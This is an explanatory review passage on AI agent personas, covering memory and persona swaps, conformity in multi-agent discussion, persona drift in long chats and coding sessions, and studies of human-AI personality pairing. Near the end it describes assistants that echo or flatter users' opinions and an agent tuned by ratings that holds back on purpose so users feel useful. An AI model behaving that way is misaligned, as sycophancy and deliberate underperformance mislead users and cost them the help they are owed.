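The table shows how far the results were from the ordinary agents' average, on a scale where 0 is that average and 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme result. The figures for mismatched copies are averages over 20 ordinary agents.

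| Persona | Ordinary memory | Authoritarian memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.187 | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | 0.567 | 0.898 |

Both mismatched copies came out between the two originals. Replacing only the memory moved an ordinary agent

(0.604 − 0.187) / (0.898 − 0.187) ≈ 59%

of the way to the authoritarian one, and replacing only the persona moved it 53% of the way. Memory had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs. The difference is small, and all 20 pairs used the same authoritarian agent, so a different persona or a different set of memories could reverse it.

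Alisch and colleagues also swapped agents' memories inside the running world, this time along with their conversation histories. The authoritarian agent had stopped communicating by then. An ordinary agent given the authoritarian agent's memory and history took no actions in the next 24 hours, while an unaltered copy took 49. This is weak evidence about personality, because the history was a long record of inactivity that the model could simply continue.

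In a more informative test, the researchers swapped the memory and history of two active agents, one of them called Leonard. The agent that received Leonard's memory and history sent 1,148 messages to particular agents, while its unaltered copy sent 53. Of the 1,148 messages, 37% went to Leonard's former regular contacts. When the researchers swapped only the personas of the same two agents, their level of activity changed, but their preference for private messages or public posts hardly changed.

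### Why memory and persona are hard to separate

Each agent wrote its own memory, so its persona had already influenced the contents. The findings above therefore don't mean that experience shapes an agent slightly more than its persona does. Alisch and colleagues give the example of an agent that nobody replies to. An agent with an anxious persona would probably record this, while one with a task-focused persona might not. The persona can also affect whom the agent talks to and how it words its notes.

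An authoritarian agent writes its memory notes in its own voice, so the notes are partly a second authoritarian profile. When an ordinary agent receives them, its behaviour may change because of the events they describe or because of their wording. To separate the two, researchers could have a neutral program write up the same events, or have the ordinary agent rewrite the notes in its own voice before using them. If its behaviour still changed, the events would be responsible; otherwise, the wording would be.

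The result still matters to developers, because an agent that passes persona tests with an empty memory may behave differently once its memory fills up.

### When is changing one's view a failure?

Suppose an agent has to represent Bulgarian opinion on Ukraine, and an Italian agent makes a good argument against membership. The argument contains no information about what Bulgarians think, so the Bulgarian agent should keep its answer. If it is instead simulating a Bulgarian in a discussion, it should change its mind roughly as often as a real Bulgarian would. Baltaji and colleagues had survey data on people's opinions but not on how discussion changes them, so their results cannot show whether 46% is too high for a lone dissenter.

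A representative's public statements matter most, because a dissenter that votes with the majority leaves its country unrepresented, even if it returns to its original opinion in private. Baltaji and colleagues suggest asking the agents privately after the discussion, which recovers some of these opinions.

An agent that represents someone can still adjust its position when it learns something new. If an agent booking a room for a customer finds out that the cheap rooms have gone, it should adjust its offer. It fails only if it stops looking for the best deal for the customer, as the echoing agents did.

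If an agent's job is to find the right answer, changing its answer is good when that corrects a mistake, whatever the persona's original opinion was. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o other agents' answers in cases where it kept its own answer when reconsidering alone. It adopted one of the other agents' answers in 29% of these cases. Of the 960 adoptions, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

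In an experiment with four peers, the agents answered correctly in 14% of cases when one peer was right and 89% when three were. A lone specialist with the right answer would therefore often fail to persuade such a team, but would do more good by keeping its answer than by giving in.

Seeing the other agents' full reasoning improved individual answers but not the group's vote. The majority was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions, the same as when the agents had reconsidered alone, and the discussion used 57% more tokens. Hao and colleagues also tried to make agents less likely to adopt their peers' answers. This prevented some new mistakes but also some corrections, and accuracy did not detectably improve. An instruction to stand firm could therefore suit an agent that represents someone, but it is a poor substitute for checking the answer when the team is trying to get it right.

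## Does a persona last through long conversations and work sessions?

An agent can lose its persona even when nobody disagrees with it, just because the conversation is long. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models still follow their opening instructions after several rounds of chat.

The researchers wrote 100 system prompts, which included characters to play, languages to speak, facts to remember and formats to use. Two copies of the same model, each with a different prompt, then talked for eight rounds. Afterwards the researchers went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question and had the agent answer it. For an agent told to reply in French, for example, the question was what to do in London as a tourist, and a program estimated the probability that the answer was in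 French. The test answers never became part of the conversation, so an early test could not influence a later one.

On average across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its own prompt less and less as the rounds went by. It also increasingly followed its partner's prompt, which it had never seen. For example, an agent told to speak French could start to sound joyful because its partner had been told to be joyful. GPT-3.5 also drifted.

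### The attention-decay hypothesis

Li and colleagues suggest that models drift because they pay less attention to the system prompt as a conversation grows. A model contains many attention heads, components that collect information from earlier tokens. For each new token, a head gives every token in the context a weight, and the weights add up to one. The system prompt's share is

π(t) = α(t, 1) + α(t, 2) + … + α(t, s)

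where t is the number of tokens so far, s is the number in the system prompt and α(t, i) is the weight on token i. If all the weights were equal, this share would be s/t. A profile of 100 tokens would get 10% of the attention after 1,000 tokens and 2.5% after 4,000.

In 12 conversations with Llama 2 7B, the share actually fell less smoothly, staying almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropping sharply from one turn to the next. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model's own words have internal representations similar to those already in the context, whereas a partner's words can add new directions that compete with the prompt. If this is right, a long exchange should weaken a persona more than a single long reply does.

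The evidence for the hypothesis is limited. The published measurements of attention cover one head in a 7-billion-parameter model, while the drift results come from a model ten times larger. Attention and persona adherence both fell as the conversations grew longer, but one need not have caused the other. When the researchers increased the model's attention to the system prompt as it wrote, they got a better balance between stability and performance than by repeating the prompt. But extra attention might reduce drift whatever its cause.

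Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depended mostly on the latest message. Fading attention can't easily explain this either.

As a persona fades, the model often reverts to the default assistant. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven open and closed models in long dialogues. The models became less faithful to their personas over time, especially in goal-oriented conversations, where they had to stay in character and follow instructions at once. At the start, models without a persona followed instructions better, which fits the losses that Ji and colleagues found in single answers. As the dialogues went on, the answers of models with personas became more like those of models without them. An agent at work could therefore follow instructions better as its persona fades.

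### Measuring drift in real coding sessions

Coding agents often work for far longer than eight rounds. For the benchmark *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 work sessions from 29 volunteers who had used Claude Code or Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The sessions had between 28 and 2,484 user turns. In 42 of them, the software had compacted the context at least once, replacing older material with a summary.

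The benchmark assigns no personas. It tests whether the default assistant keeps its usual manner after hours of work. Asking an agent personal questions during a session would change the session, so the researchers copied the context at a chosen point, asked one question in the copy, and then discarded the copy.

They had 25 questions, in five groups:

- Identity, such as "Who are you?"
- Experience, such as whether the model ever gets tired.
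- Preferences, such as its favourite book.
- Its relationship with the user, such as whether the two are friends.
- Its life as a coder, such as its favourite programming language.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that disclaims personal preferences and then compares several languages gets a 3, while one that simply picks Python gets a 0. The main results use only the five questions about coding.

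A long context might change a model's answers just because it is long. For each real context, Ding and colleagues therefore made a control out of meaningless filler text with the same number of characters and the same turn structure. If J is the average score on question p, and there are n questions, the drift gap is

Δ = (1/n) Σ [J(filler, p) − J(real, p)]

A positive gap means the real session made the answers less typical of an assistant. The scores below are for Claude Sonnet 4.5 near the end of one session, with ten answers to each question in each context.

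| Question | Filler | Real session | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite programming language | 2.80 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Ever debugged a frustrating problem | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| Most beautiful kind of code | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Ever tired of helping with bugs | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Which part of itself it would redesign | 1.90 | 1.50 | 0.40 |

The differences add up to 5.90, and dividing by five gives a gap of 1.18.

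More than half of this gap comes from the question about debugging. An agent with a long coding session in its context has some basis for saying yes, while one that has seen only filler has none. A low score on this question may therefore partly reflect an accurate description of the session. Without this question, the average difference would still be substantial, at about 0.73.

### Results for 23 models

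The researchers compared 23 models on one representative Claude Code session with 1,242 user turns, 9,643 agent steps and six compactions. They tested nearly all of the models at 12 points in the session. Seventeen lost at least 0.30 points compared with the filler. The table shows seven of the 23.

| Model | Filler | Real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
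| Nemotron Super 120B | 2.53 | 1.70 | +0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | +0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

Neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted how much a model would drift. Opus 4.1 had little room to fall because it already scored only 0.88 with filler, though Ding and colleagues treat it as an important unexplained exception among the Claude models. Llama 3.3 is a better example of stability because its answers were typical of an assistant in both contexts.

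The newest models differ just as much. In a September 2026 test on ten sessions, the gap was 0.01 for GPT-6, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 1.20 for Claude Opus 5.

The size of a gap can also depend on the judge. The main judge gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.165 across all 57 sessions. Four other judge models gave lower figures, the lowest being −0.116, and the consensus of all five was 0.037, or about 1% of the scale. This is too small to show that Sonnet 5 drifted in any way a user would notice. The ranking of models was more dependable, since every judge found larger gaps for Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

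### An early shift that compaction does not undo

Ding and colleagues tested four Claude models at eight points in the first 1,500 steps of a session. In three of them, the gap rose above 0.6 within the first 25 steps, rather than growing slowly as it would if the persona wore away gradually. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 at the first step, Haiku 4.5 went from 0.24 to 0.64 by step 5, and Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. After that, the gaps moved up and down without a clear trend, though each had a margin of error of around 0.4. Opus 4.1 stayed near zero throughout.

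Similarly, in the larger collection of sessions, the gap was already there at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and was slightly smaller by the end. The main comparisons used a fixed window of about 30,000 characters, which could hide an effect that builds up with length. With untruncated contexts, the gap changed by only 0.01 from start to finish, but the confidence interval ran from −0.17 to +0.18, so a slow build-up of moderate size is still possible.

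Attention decay is a poor explanation for this early shift, because the assistant's manner comes mainly from training, not from a profile at the start of the context, and the filler was as long as the real text. The model seems more likely to be treating the session as a sample of how this assistant talks and continuing in the same way, which could take only a few steps.

Compaction removes most of the earlier conversation, but it did little, if anything, to restore the original manner. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to +0.02. This may be because the model still treats a summary of real work as real work.

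Compaction could affect an assigned profile differently. If the harness keeps the profile in the system prompt and summarises only the conversation, compaction would leave the profile intact and remove some of the text that competes with it. If the user introduced the persona during the conversation, the summary could drop it. ContextEcho has no assigned profiles, so it does not measure how often either happens.

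### What changed in the models' answers

Personality drift seems to have a more general cause than the agent's own experiences. In the controls, sessions from unrelated projects and real sessions with their messages shuffled caused nearly the same shift as the agent's actual session, with average differences below 0.02 points.

The models' answers about what they were also changed little. In six models with clear drift, the average gap was 0.09 on identity questions, compared with 0.61 on coding questions and 0.63 on questions about the relationship with the user. On simple factual questions, such as the capital of France, 21 of 22 models showed no gap. The main change after a real session was that the models were more willing to express preferences and talk about themselves as if they had experiences.

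Most of the 23 models were also continuing a session Claude had produced. GPT-4.1, for instance, may have picked up some of Claude's tone from the transcript, which is different from drifting during its own work. In the same model, Claude Code sessions caused about twice as much drift as Codex sessions. The 57-session study included both kinds, but nobody has tested all 23 models on sessions they produced themselves.

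The change in manner is not simply movement along the Assistant Axis either. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end of the axis, its activations recovered, but its answers did not become more typical of an assistant, and their average score fell by 0.24.

### Format, length and tool calls

A coding agent that names a favourite language does little harm, so the researchers looked for practical problems by asking models for a single terminal command with no introduction or formatting. The four Claude models in the main comparison broke this rule more often after a real session than after filler. Other companies' models mostly kept to the format, although several wrote far longer answers.

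The next table compares these drawbacks with the drift gap. The format column shows the percentage-point difference in compliance between real and filler contexts. The length column shows the median ratio of answer lengths in the representative session.

| Model | Drift gap | Difference in format compliance | Length compared with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | +0.83 | 52.9 | 2.3× |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.72 | 20.3 | 6.8× |
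| Sonnet 4.5 | +0.63 | 37.9 | 7.5× |
| Opus 4.1 | −0.05 | 17.5 | 7.9× |

Opus 4.1's answers lengthened the most, although its manner did not measurably change. Haiku 4.5 changed most in manner and least in length. This makes it doubtful that the change in persona caused the longer answers. A context full of real code may give a model more to write about, whatever its manner.

The effect also depended on how strictly the request defined the answer. When Sonnet 4.6 had to reply with one exact word or a fixed piece of JSON (a structured data format), its answers were as long after a real session as after filler. When asked for one sentence, it kept to that length but wrote about the session's topic.

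Recent context from a session helped models continue its work. Ding and colleagues stopped the representative session at 25 different points, gave three models the recent context and compared their next tool call with the one in the original transcript. As a control, they gave the models an equally long extract from an unrelated GPT session. The details of the calls matched the original more closely with the real context than with the control, by 0.15 for Sonnet 4.6, 0.19 for Mistral Small and 0.22 for Kimi K2.6.

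The benefit almost certainly came from information in the session, such as file names and error messages. Sonnet 4.6 improved by 0.32 when the recent context involved the same kind of task as the next step, and by 0.02 when it did not. The averages exclude cases where a model failed to produce a usable tool call. When the researchers counted these as zero, the gains shrank to between 0.07 and 0.14, and only Kimi's was statistically significant.

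### A single reminder

Ding and colleagues tried to restore the model's default manner by inserting four short messages, about 78 tokens in all, just before the next question. The messages tell the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no opinions about the user, then show it one example of a correctly formatted command.

Any short, orderly exchange might make a model more formal, so the researchers also inserted exchanges in the same format about unrelated matters, such as unit conversions. The results below are for Sonnet 5 across ten sessions.

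| Inserted text | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Writing short headings | 1.90 |
| Converting units | 2.00 |
| Writing numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Reminder and example | 2.91 |
| Written instructions repeated before and after the session | 2.99 |

Converting units produced about a third as much improvement as the reminder, so part of the effect is unrelated to identity. Repeating the instructions in two places worked slightly better than the single reminder but used about twice as many tokens.

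The reminder also nearly gives the model the answers to the test. A model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences can simply repeat this when asked which code it finds most beautiful. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.47 with filler, 0.83 after real sessions and 3.00 after the reminder. The reminder made it much more guarded than it was in the filler control, so it did not restore the model's original manner.

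The effect on the answers lasted. Sonnet 4.5 still gave five perfect scores out of five after 20 more exchanges, and Sonnet 5 stayed near the top of the scale about 100 messages later. By contrast, the effect of restating the session's goal faded.

The identity part of the reminder made no detectable difference to formatting. Sonnet 5 met four strict format requirements 82.1% of the time with no insertion, 90.2% with the reminder and 89.4% with the unit conversions. A developer who only wants well-formatted output could insert a neutral example without mentioning the agent's persona.

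### When to intervene and what to say

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested reminders of an assigned persona, a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them written by the student.

After every four messages, the same four models rated the student's behaviour on 18 ADHD symptoms, giving a total score from 0 to 54. With no intervention, the total fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last.

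Some of this fall may be natural. The judges saw only the latest four messages, and a student who has already talked about losing an assignment has little reason to bring it up again. Leins and colleagues had no real conversations to compare with, so they could not tell how much a person's score would fall.

The researchers tried three kinds of message: a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona, the complete profile, and an instruction generated for the situation by a monitoring model. The monitoring model compared the latest ratings with the first ones, and its instruction listed which symptoms the agent should show more or less. The researchers sent the reminder and the profile either at three fixed times or whenever the score had moved far enough from its starting value. They tested the instruction only with the score-based timing.

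| Intervention | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Reminder, fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22 |
| Reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27 |
| Full profile, fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35 |
| Full profile, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38 |
| Specific instruction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87 |

The percentages cover only the period after the second rating, when the interventions could start to work. In that period, the score fell by 2.39 points per rating without intervention and by 0.32 with specific instructions, which is 87% slower. Over the whole conversation, it fell by 19.9 points without intervention and by 7.7 with specific instructions, which is 61% less.

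Waiting for drift before intervening had no overall advantage over intervening on a fixed schedule. It did not save messages either, because agents given the full profile or the reminder typically crossed the drift threshold four or five times. By the time a monitor detects drift, the agent has already been out of character for several messages.

The benefit of each message was also brief. Leins and colleagues added it to the context for one reply and then removed it. When they restated the full profile at fixed times, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over intervals that included a message and fell by 5.2 over the others. The second figure exaggerates the contrast because it includes the steep drop at the start, but one restatement did not preserve the persona for the rest of the conversation. The effect of Ding and colleagues' reminder lasted much longer, but they left it in the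 context and used it to ask for the default assistant's own manner.

The 87% is the most striking result, but it also needs the most caution. The monitor worked from the same 18 symptoms the judges scored, so it could steer the agent towards the test without making it a more convincing student. The instruction also took account of what the two friends were discussing, which the other messages did not. Finally, the monitor tried to keep the agent behaving as it had in its first few messages, so if the agent had started with a caricature of ADHD, the monitor would have preserved it.

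### Relabelling the conversation

When two agents talk, one of them may lose its persona because it confuses its own words with its partner's. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) changes how the conversation history appears to each agent. The software stores every message with the speaker's fixed identity, "Client" or "Responder". Before an agent replies, the software relabels that agent's earlier messages as SELF and the other agent's as PARTNER. The messages and their order stay the same.

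They tested this on GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in conversations of up to 20 messages. The clients answered questions about their concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation and at intervals during it. As Ko and Geiping did, the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers, and then calculated

drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

where E(A₀) represents the answer before the conversation and E(Aₜ) the answer at turn t. The result is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it grows as the answers diverge. Relabelling reduced drift by between 0.006 and 0.042, and the reduction was significant in eight of nine comparisons.

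This measure counts every change as drift, so a client who came for help with anxiety and now feels calmer would score as less stable, even though the conversation helped.

The effect on echoing, the failure that Shekkizhar and colleagues found in customer agents, was much larger. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the usual labels, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the labels SELF and PARTNER. A judge model still flagged echoing in 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, and for one pair the rate it flagged rose from 4% to 7% after relabelling. The annotators disagreed with the judge in all of these cases, so the claim that relabelling eliminates echoing holds only if the annotators were right.

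Many chat formats already label the model's own messages as the assistant's and everything else as the user's, which has much the same effect. Li and colleagues used such a format, and their agents still drifted. Clear labels can keep an agent from treating its partner's words as its own, but they don't repeat anything in its profile.

### Training the persona into the model

Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, used fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, to make Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-OSS 120B imitate real participants in public meetings. The data came from recordings of an appeals court, a school board and a district council. The researchers then simulated meetings and used a classifier, trained on the real transcripts, to predict which participant each generated message was meant to imitate.

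Between the first and last tenth of each meeting, the classifier's accuracy rose or fell by an average of 0.128 with profiles in the prompt but no fine-tuning. With fine-tuning, the average change was 0.080.

Fine-tuned models were more stable in 12 of the 18 comparisons. If training made no difference and the comparisons were independent, a result at least this good would occur about 12% of the time. The benefit also varied by model. Without fine-tuning, Llama's speakers were about as recognisable at the end as at the start, so training had little drift to remove. The largest improvements were in the court simulations, where GPT-OSS's accuracy fell by about 0.4 without training.

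The fine-tuned agents often became easier to recognise as a meeting went on. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that later parts of a simulation resemble the training examples more closely because those examples also began mid-discussion. The average of 0.080 counts such improvements as drift, so it understates how well the trained personas lasted.

Although the meetings were long, the software kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of discussion, well under a thousand words, so an agent never had to follow its profile with hours of earlier conversation in its context. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about agents that work with a full context all day.

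The fine-tuned models still depended on the profile. When Merrill and Srivastava removed the system prompt in another test, the classifier's accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.22. Accuracy rose when they removed only the example quotations or the statistics about a person's speaking habits, which suggests that a short profile is enough once the model has learned how someone talks.

### What should stay the same?

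These studies use different measures of stability. A developer might want Dr Ana Ruiz, the invented immunologist, to have the same manner, give the same facts about herself, hold the same values or act the same way at the end of a session as at the start.

Manner, which for Dr Ruiz means her bluntness, is the part of a persona that changed most clearly in these experiments. How much this matters depends on her job. If she is a character in a museum exhibit, the change matters because visitors meet a polite, generic assistant instead of the character. A softer tone is harmless when she is reviewing a vaccine trial, as long as she still reports every problem.

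The facts about her, such as her name, employer and sixty papers, should never change unless the developer changes them. The models tested in ContextEcho still answered questions about who they were in nearly the usual way after thousands of steps, but that identity came from their training. An invented career exists only in the profile, so this result gives little reassurance that an agent would still remember it. Li and colleagues' prompts did include facts to remember, but the overall stability score combines results for those facts with results for languages, formats and characters.

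Ruiz's values, such as putting patient safety above speed, matter only when they conflict with another goal. None of ContextEcho's 25 questions creates such a conflict. A model could start to name a favourite programming language without becoming less careful with a patient's data, or become careless while keeping its formal tone. Luz de Araujo and colleagues sensibly measured safety separately from persona fidelity.

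Reliability here means making the same choice when the situation is the same. This does not always mean repeating the same action, since a cautious scientist repeats a test when the result is doubtful and stops when five repeats have agreed. Reliability can also conflict with keeping the same tone. A developer could restore an agent's usual tone by starting a new session, but the agent would then lose the file names and error messages that had helped it make the right tool call.

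## How does an agent's assigned personality affect the people it works with?

People who work with an agent rarely see its profile. They see its behaviour and whatever identity the developer chooses to show them, such as a name or a face. In *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) tested whether an agent's personality changes the work a person produces with it. The final version, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026, no longer reports some of the first version's results.

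### Making advertisements with an agent

In October 2024, 1,258 people in the United States each spent 40 minutes making display ads for a real think tank's year-end report. Each worked with a GPT-4o agent that could chat, edit the text, choose pictures and generate new ones. The software called the agent every ten seconds, and the agent could then act or wait. Only the person could submit an ad. The researchers did not tell participants until afterwards whether their partner was a human or an AI.

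The researchers based the agents' personalities on the Big Five, a standard set of traits in psychology: openness to new ideas, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). They set each trait to high or low at random, which gives 32 possible personalities, and put a detailed description of a person with those traits in the agent's prompt. They measured the participants' own traits with a ten-question survey that had two questions per trait.

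Because the agents' traits were assigned at random, differences between agents can't be explained by which participants worked with them. The participants' own traits were not assigned, so if outgoing participants react differently to an agent, the cause could be their extraversion or something that goes with it, such as their age or job. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that participants rated their own conscientiousness at 0.79 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Most of the "less conscientious" participants therefore still rated themselves as fairly conscientious.

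The pairs submitted 7,266 ads. About 1,200 other people each rated 40 of the ads from 1 to 7 on the text, the image and how likely they were to click. Each ad's quality was measured by the average of these three ratings. (The paper gives the number of raters as 1,995, but also states that 1,200 people started the survey and five dropped out.) The researchers then ran nearly 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, which displayed them almost five million times.

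### How to read a pairing effect

In the first version of the paper, conscientious agents lowered the quality of the ads' text on average across all participants, and extraverted agents raised it. These average differences are called main effects. An interaction is how much such an effect depends on the person. The largest interaction in the study was between the person's extraversion and the agent's conscientiousness, at 0.39 standard deviations of ad quality.

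The invented scores below, in standard deviations, show how an interaction of that size could arise. For simplicity, they cover only two kinds of people.

| Person | Less conscientious agent | More conscientious agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 0.00 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Outgoing | +0.20 | −0.09 | −0.29 |

In this example, outgoing people's ads were 0.29 worse with the more conscientious agent, and reserved people's ads were 0.10 better. The interaction is the difference between these two changes, −0.29 − 0.10 = −0.39, so it is larger than the drop for outgoing people alone.

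Matching makes sense here because each kind of person does better with a different agent. Suppose all the scores with the more conscientious agent were 0.15 lower. The changes would be −0.05 and −0.44, and the interaction would still be −0.39. But both kinds of people would do better with the less conscientious agent, so a developer could give it to all users without knowing their personalities. A large interaction is therefore not enough to justify matching.

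### Which pairings made a difference

The strongest effects on ad quality in the final paper were all harmful. Extraverted people and neurotic people made worse ads with conscientious agents, and conscientious people made worse ads with agreeable agents. The interaction effects for neurotic and conscientious people were between 0.26 and 0.29 standard deviations.

Five human traits and five agent traits give 25 possible interactions for every outcome. If none of them were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one passing the usual 5% threshold would be

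1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72%

The problem was worse for teamwork, because participants rated six aspects of it, such as communication and effort, which brought the number of tests to 150. The first version of the paper reported 20 significant results. For example, neurotic agents raised communication ratings among agreeable people and lowered them among conscientious ones. Chance alone would produce seven or eight significant results on average, and these would tend to cluster, since a participant who liked one aspect of the teamwork probably liked the others.

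The final version corrects for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values in a group of m tests from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k for which

p(k) ≤ 0.05 × k / m

Only the k smallest p-values count as significant. If only one result in a group of 25 tests is significant, its p-value must be 0.002 or less, rather than 0.05. The aim is to keep the expected share of false results among the significant ones below 5%.

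With this correction, the paper found no reliable effect of pairing on teamwork, although its discussion still lists teamwork as one of the improvements. The first version also reported effects on productivity, measured by the number of ads submitted. For instance, agreeable people made more ads with open agents, and fewer but better ads with neurotic agents. The final version moved productivity to the appendix and draws no conclusion from it.

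The older claims are still circulating despite the correction. *What is personality pairing?*, a page from MIT Sloan, Aral's own business school, reports that conscientious agents make extraverted people more productive. In the final paper, that pairing had the worst effect on quality.

Ads by neurotic people who had worked with neurotic agents got a higher click-through rate on X, even after adjusting for ad quality (p = 0.036). This was also the only pairing in which the partners used significantly more directive language, telling each other what to do. Ju and Aral think this may help explain the clicks, but they do not claim to have shown it. Only about half the participants had an ad in this part of the study. X's software also chose who saw each ad, so the result partly reflects the audience.

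A general rule is hard to find in these results. Ju and Aral conclude that people do better with an agent whose traits differ from their own, because team members can fill each other's gaps. But the three harmful pairings also combined different traits, and two of the three best pairings in the press release, MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026), combined the same trait (extraverted people with extraverted agents, and conscientious people with conscientious agents). The third paired open people with conscientious agents.

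The researchers preregistered the experiment but not a short list of pairings they expected to work, and they recommend a new study that preregisters one. It would be better if somebody else ran that study, since Ju and Aral co-founded a company that sells AI personalization.

### Did the agents behave as their profiles described?

An agent prompted to be outgoing may not act that way, so Ju and Aral checked the agents' messages for signs of each trait. For example, they expected extraverted agents to write with more enthusiasm and more exclamation marks, and agreeable agents to ask permission more often.

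All five traits showed up in the messages, but only just. The researchers measured the difference between high and low versions of a trait with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.17. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen score from the high group beats one from the low group with probability

Φ(d/√2)

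where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This comes to between 53% and 55%, when two identical groups would give 50%. Most participants would probably not have noticed which version of a trait their partner had.

It is therefore surprising that the pairings seem to have affected the ads so much. The check covered only messages, so the agents may have differed more in how they edited text and chose pictures. Some of its measures were also crude, such as judging conscientiousness by the length of an agent's first message. Alternatively, luck may have inflated the pairing effects that stood out.

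The experiment used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and newer models might act out their personalities more or less strongly. Ju and Aral expect the effects of particular pairings to depend on the model. They argue that pairing should still matter with any model whose behaviour changes with the prompt, but their experiment could not test this. In teams made only of agents, mixing personalities brought little reliable benefit.

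### The same agent with a different name

A developer can also change an agent's apparent identity without changing its behaviour. *Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds* (Tilo, 2026) describes an experiment in which University of Limerick researchers asked 189 people to work with AI assistants and reward them with money. The assistants all used the same language model but appeared as a text chatbot, a desk robot, or a human-like figure called either Johan or Johanna.

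Participants paid Johanna, a human-like female AI figure, 10.25% less than Johan, a male one, for the same work. Both women and men did this, although participants had said they had no preference for male or female attributes in an AI. Participants paid both figures more than the desk robot.

However, participants' trust in Johan and Johanna did not differ significantly, and neither did the credit they gave them. Euronews' *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026) nevertheless reported that people tend to trust male-presenting agents more. Participants did see Johanna as less human-like, which may have affected the payments, but the two figures presumably differed in more than gender. Testing several male and several female figures would show whether the payment gap is due to gender or to these two designs.

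*AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi et al., 2025) reports a study in which 402 people played the prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI, and as male, female, non-binary or gender-neutral. A player may defect to exploit a partner they expect to cooperate, or because they fear the partner will defect. Participants exploited female-labelled AI partners more than female-labelled humans, and distrusted male-labelled AI partners more than male-labelled humans.

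Neither result shows whether a label changes how well people catch an agent's mistakes. Someone could pay Johanna less and still accept all of its errors. To find out, researchers would have to put the same errors into the same work, show that work under different names or job titles, and count how many people notice the errors. The experiment would matter most for expert titles, because they are poor evidence that a model is right.

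### Should developers match agents to their users?

AI tools help some people much more than others. Most experiments have given everybody the same assistant, and Ju and Aral suggest that part of the variation may come from a poor fit between assistant and person. Changing a prompt takes little effort, so even a modest improvement from matching agents to people would be worthwhile. The results also suggest that developers could help just by avoiding the worst combinations, such as a very agreeable agent for a conscientious person. That combination may work badly because the agent asks for approval when it should be pointing out problems, though the experiment did not test this.

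Some of these benefits do not require matching. Ju and Aral cite a 2026 study by Wan and Kalman, who found that people's creative work becomes more alike when they all use an AI with the same prompt, and that a variety of personas prevents this. A developer could get that variety by assigning personalities at random.

Matching an agent to people also requires deciding what the match is for, because the agent people like best may not be the one that helps them most. In *Human–AI collaboration*, an experiment in which people played a decision-making game alongside different agents, an agent's productivity did not strongly predict whether people preferred it. They liked agents that let them make a meaningful contribution, and they disliked falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. A company that adjusts its agent according to users' ratings could therefore end up with one that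 holds back so that users feel useful.

Assistants that share their users' opinions are a bigger worry. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people interacted with assistants that took on particular personalities and opinions. Participants consistently preferred the assistants that shared their opinions and found them more trustworthy. An assistant told to share someone's opinion is no more likely to be right, so the extra trust has no basis. It is most harmful when the user is wrong, because the assistant confirms the mistake and the user has less reason to check. A system that learns from users' satisfaction could easily drift from matching their temperament to matching their opinions.

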